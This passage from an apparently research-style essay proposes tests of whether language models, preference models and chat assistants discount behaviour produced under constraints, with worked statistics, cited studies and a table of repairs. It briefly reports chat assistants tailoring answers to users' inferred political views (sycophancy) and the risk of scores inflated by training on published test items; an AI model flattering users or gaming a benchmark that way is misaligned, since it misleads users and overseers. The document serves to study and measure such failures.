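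A chat assistant could rate the same employees' attitudes from 1 to 7. Suppose its averages were 6.2 and 1.8 for free choices, a gap of 4.4, and 5.1 and 3.3 for constrained ones, a gap of 1.8. The ratio of the constrained gap to the free one would be 0.41. With 50 cases in each group and ratings that typically vary by 1.5 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.26 to 0.55. That includes 0.33, so the tester could not conclude that the assistant discounts too little. With 500 cases in each group, the interval would run from 0.36 to 0.45, and the tester could draw that conclusion.

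The flip rate is the share of cases in which the system changes its answer when only its viewpoint changes. Li and colleagues, for example, had models judge a failed task both as agent and as auditor. The rate is hard to interpret alone, because a system that picked between two answers by coin toss would flip half the time.

The direction of the changes is more informative than the flip rate. Suppose a system changes its answer in 40 of 200 cases, a flip rate of 20%. In 30 of the 40, it blames the situation when answering as the agent and blames the agent when answering as the auditor. The other 10 go the opposite way. The difference of 20 cases is the better measure of bias. If viewpoint had no systematic effect, the difference would typically be about 6 (the square root of 40), so a difference of 20 is unlikely to be due to chance.

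### Preference models

Researchers already test preference models with paired answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a method that rewrites an answer to exaggerate one feature, then measures how often the model prefers the rewritten version and how far its preferences depart from those of the majority of human judges. The method in *DynaCF* (2026) removes superficial features, such as formatting or wordiness, from the better answer and measures how much its lead over the worse one changes. In both tests, an ideal preference model ignores changes that do not make an answer better or worse.

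A test for constraints needs to change something that should affect the system's answer. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) provides a template. It has over 20,000 items in which the better of two answers depends on the context. Every context has a counterpart that reverses the preference, so a model cannot do well by learning which answer people generally like. The items are rather easy, because GPT-4 Turbo generated them in a way that favoured clear cases.

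No published test seems to apply this design to constraints on the user, so this is a proposal. A user asks for help with a speech in favour of charging drivers to enter the city centre. In one version she adds, "I chose this side", and in the other, "My debating coach gave me this side." Two possible answers both help with the speech, but one also suggests campaign groups she could join. The tester asks people in each position which answer they would prefer.

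Suppose 80% of users who chose their own side prefer the answer with campaign groups, compared with 35% of users whose coach assigned their side. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that answer should score ln(80/20), or 1.4, higher than the alternative for the first group and 0.6 lower for the second, a drop of 2.0. If a preference model scores it 1.4 higher for the first group and 1.1 higher for the second, the drop is only 0.3, or 15% of the necessary correction. The preferences must come from the users themselves, because outside raters who overlook the coach would approve of the same mistake.

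### Chat assistants

A modern equivalent of the assigned essay is the essay that people often ask a chatbot to write. The chatbot might later infer that they agree with what they requested. No published study appears to have tested this.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) comes close to testing for correspondence bias. It mentions the assigned essay in its account of the fundamental attribution error, but its test compares how a model explains a controversial action as the actor and as an observer, which measures the actor–observer asymmetry instead.

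In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini described users' political views from their conversations, and the users mostly rated the descriptions as accurate. Users could rate even a vague description as accurate, so an estimate on a numerical scale would be a stricter test. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action* (2025) reports that ChatGPT adapted its answers to unstated political views it had inferred. A mistaken inference could therefore affect later answers without the user seeing it.

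A direct test could work as follows. Several hundred people first complete a survey that includes their view of the driving charge. Half of them choose a side, and a coin toss decides the side for the rest. Each person then asks the assistant for an essay on that side, in standard wording that mentions the choice or the coin toss. After a few unrelated questions, the tester measures the assistant's assumption in two ways:

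- The user asks the assistant to estimate her view of the charge from 0 to 100.
- The user asks for three articles about the charge, and coders who do not know her group judge which way the selection leans.

A coin toss is unrelated to anyone's opinion, so the correct ratio is 0 if everyone complies. This is a much clearer standard than the one for the Castro essays. The survey would show whether the two groups held similar views and how much a chosen essay reveals about its writer's views. Repeating the final questions in a new conversation would show whether the assistant had stored a false belief in its memory.

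Most people who request an essay do not explain why. A third group could therefore give no reason, and the correct answer would again come from the survey. The labelling instructions in *Templated or fully synthetic* (2026) classify what users request separately from their stance, so even a furious rant that ends by asking for an essay counts as a request for writing. These instructions would help researchers sort real conversations, but the rant is still evidence of what the user thinks.

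### Familiar stories and general reasoning

A model may have seen a famous story and its answer during training. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, compare this problem with the mirror test, in which an animal that touches a mark on its own forehead seems to recognise its reflection. A robot programmed to raise its arm whenever it sees a red dot would pass without recognising itself. Hu, Sosa and Ullman also warn that companies may train models on published test questions, so a newer model can score higher without reasoning any differently.

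Inventing new stories helps, but a complicated story may test general reasoning more than an understanding of people. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined which parts of Qwen2.5-14B respond when a character's belief is out of date. Mostly the same parts responded when a photograph was out of date, or when a copied variable in a computer program kept its old value. The model's success therefore didn't come only from a special ability to reason about minds.

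A value learner can use a general mechanism if it gives the right answer, but the finding suggests adding a control case without a person in it. A tester could state that a bathroom scale adds 2 kilograms, give a reading, and ask for the true weight. A system that fails to subtract the 2 kilograms has a problem with corrections in general, and training it on stories about social pressure may not help.

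Answering questions about people is also different from acting on the answers. *Position* (2024), a critique of theory-of-mind benchmarks, argues that most of them test whether a model can predict a person's behavior, not whether it adapts to that person, which is usually what matters. In its experiments with simple games, models could be good at either skill and poor at the other.

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, avoided several of these problems with a new text game. Players watch objects move between containers while characters come and go, then decide whether to give up half a point to tell or ask someone what a container holds. A player who always gives the same answer scores 50%. Without step-by-step reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while the most recent ones matched ten human participants at judging what others knew.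 Adding irrelevant events had little consistent effect on these recent models, but they became less accurate when more changes were made to what a character knew or believed, which suggests that they were tracking those changes. The same method could test whether a system accounts for constraints on a user's requests, by awarding points for giving her what she wants rather than what her instructions made her request.

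### Wording effects and uniform answers

Changing one sentence about the situation also changes the wording, which can affect a model's answer by itself. *Compared to What* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) found that changing a patient's gender in medical questions altered a model's answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing one sentence altered it 14.1% of the time, so there was no good evidence that gender itself mattered. Larger paraphrases had larger effects. On one question about treatment, 6% of answers changed when the paraphrase altered 5% of the text, and 14% changed when it altered 60%.

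Each pair in a constraint test therefore needs, for comparison, a paraphrase that changes about as much text but leaves the situation the same. Yang and colleagues also recommend comparing probabilities where possible. A fall from 0.95 to 0.85 is a real change, but a flip rate doesn't count it because the answer stays the same.

They checked their method by asking whether the patient was male, since the answer should depend heavily on the words they had changed. The equivalent here is to ask the system whether the writer chose the side. If it answers wrongly, it has missed the constraint. If it answers correctly but its ratio is still near 1, it has failed to use the constraint. Jones and Harris did a similar check by asking students how free the debater was.

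A test can also fail because the model gives nearly the same answer every time. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, ran 14 psychology studies about 1,000 times each on GPT-3.5. They could not analyse six of the studies as planned, because at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a central question. In the supermarket study of false consensus, for example, the model agreed to appear in the advertisement in 99.7% of runs, so there were almost no refusals for comparison.

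The order of the answer options can change whether a model appears to treat blame and praise differently. In the chairman story, the model gave the chairman the maximum blame for harming the environment in every run, and the maximum praise for helping it in 99% of runs. When Park and colleagues reversed the order of the options, 94% of runs still gave the maximum blame, but 96% gave no praise. The measured asymmetry went from almost none to nearly the largest possible. Reversing the options changed three of the nine uniform answers they checked.

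Wu and Dreher found a similar pattern in Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model than GPT-3.5. Its ratings of the physician's sense of duty did not vary at all in two of the four versions of the story. Testers should vary the order of the options and ask for probabilities instead of choices. They should also pick cases where the ideal observer's answer is well away from 0 and 1, so that they can detect errors in both directions. A system that always gives 0.34 for the essay with stated compliance rates is right, so uniform answers are not a fault in themselves.

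### From failure to repair

Different failures call for different repairs, and the paired cases help to tell them apart.

| Result of the test | Likely cause | Repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| The ratio is near 1, and the system does not know about the constraint | The constraint is missing from the model or the input | Add it, or infer constraints and rewards together |
| The ratio is too high, although the system describes the constraint correctly | The system does not use what it knows | Have it estimate the likelihood of the behaviour under each goal, then apply Bayes' rule |
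| The ratio is below the ideal observer's | The system thinks the constraint is stronger than it is | Measure how many people comply |
| The inferred goal changes with the system's own knowledge or interests | Projection | Remove facts the person could not have known, and state that her interests are independent |
| The inferred goal changes with luck | Outcome bias | Have raters judge the decision, or average over many outcomes |
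| The system agrees with raters but not with users | The raters share an error | Collect labels from the users themselves |
| Paraphrases change the answer as often as the constraint does | General instability | Average over several wordings before testing for bias again |

Inferring constraints and rewards together does not always work. Shah and colleagues tested a method for this on walkers who liked grass or rocks, and it could still infer a ban where the walkers only shared a dislike. It is therefore better to record the constraint where possible.

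The evidence for the second repair is better. Gelpí and colleagues found that GPT-4o inferred preferences far more accurately when a program combined its likelihood estimates. An alternative, from Tsvilodub and colleagues, is to train a model on the ideal observer's answers. To locate the problem, they also extracted the beliefs about users' tastes encoded in the model trained on true choices, and calculated the best flight from these. The beliefs contained more information than the model's own recommendations used, so more evidence about the users would not fix that part of the failure. Their tests covered only small models and simulated users, in a task where researchers could calculate the right answer. The trained model was about as accurate when one of a user's choices was random, but less accurate when three were.

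A repaired system needs to be tested again on new cases, including some in which behaviour should count fully as evidence. An assistant trained only on assigned essays might learn to say that it can never tell what anyone believes. Freely chosen essays would then no longer affect its answers either, so its ratio would be impossible to calculate.
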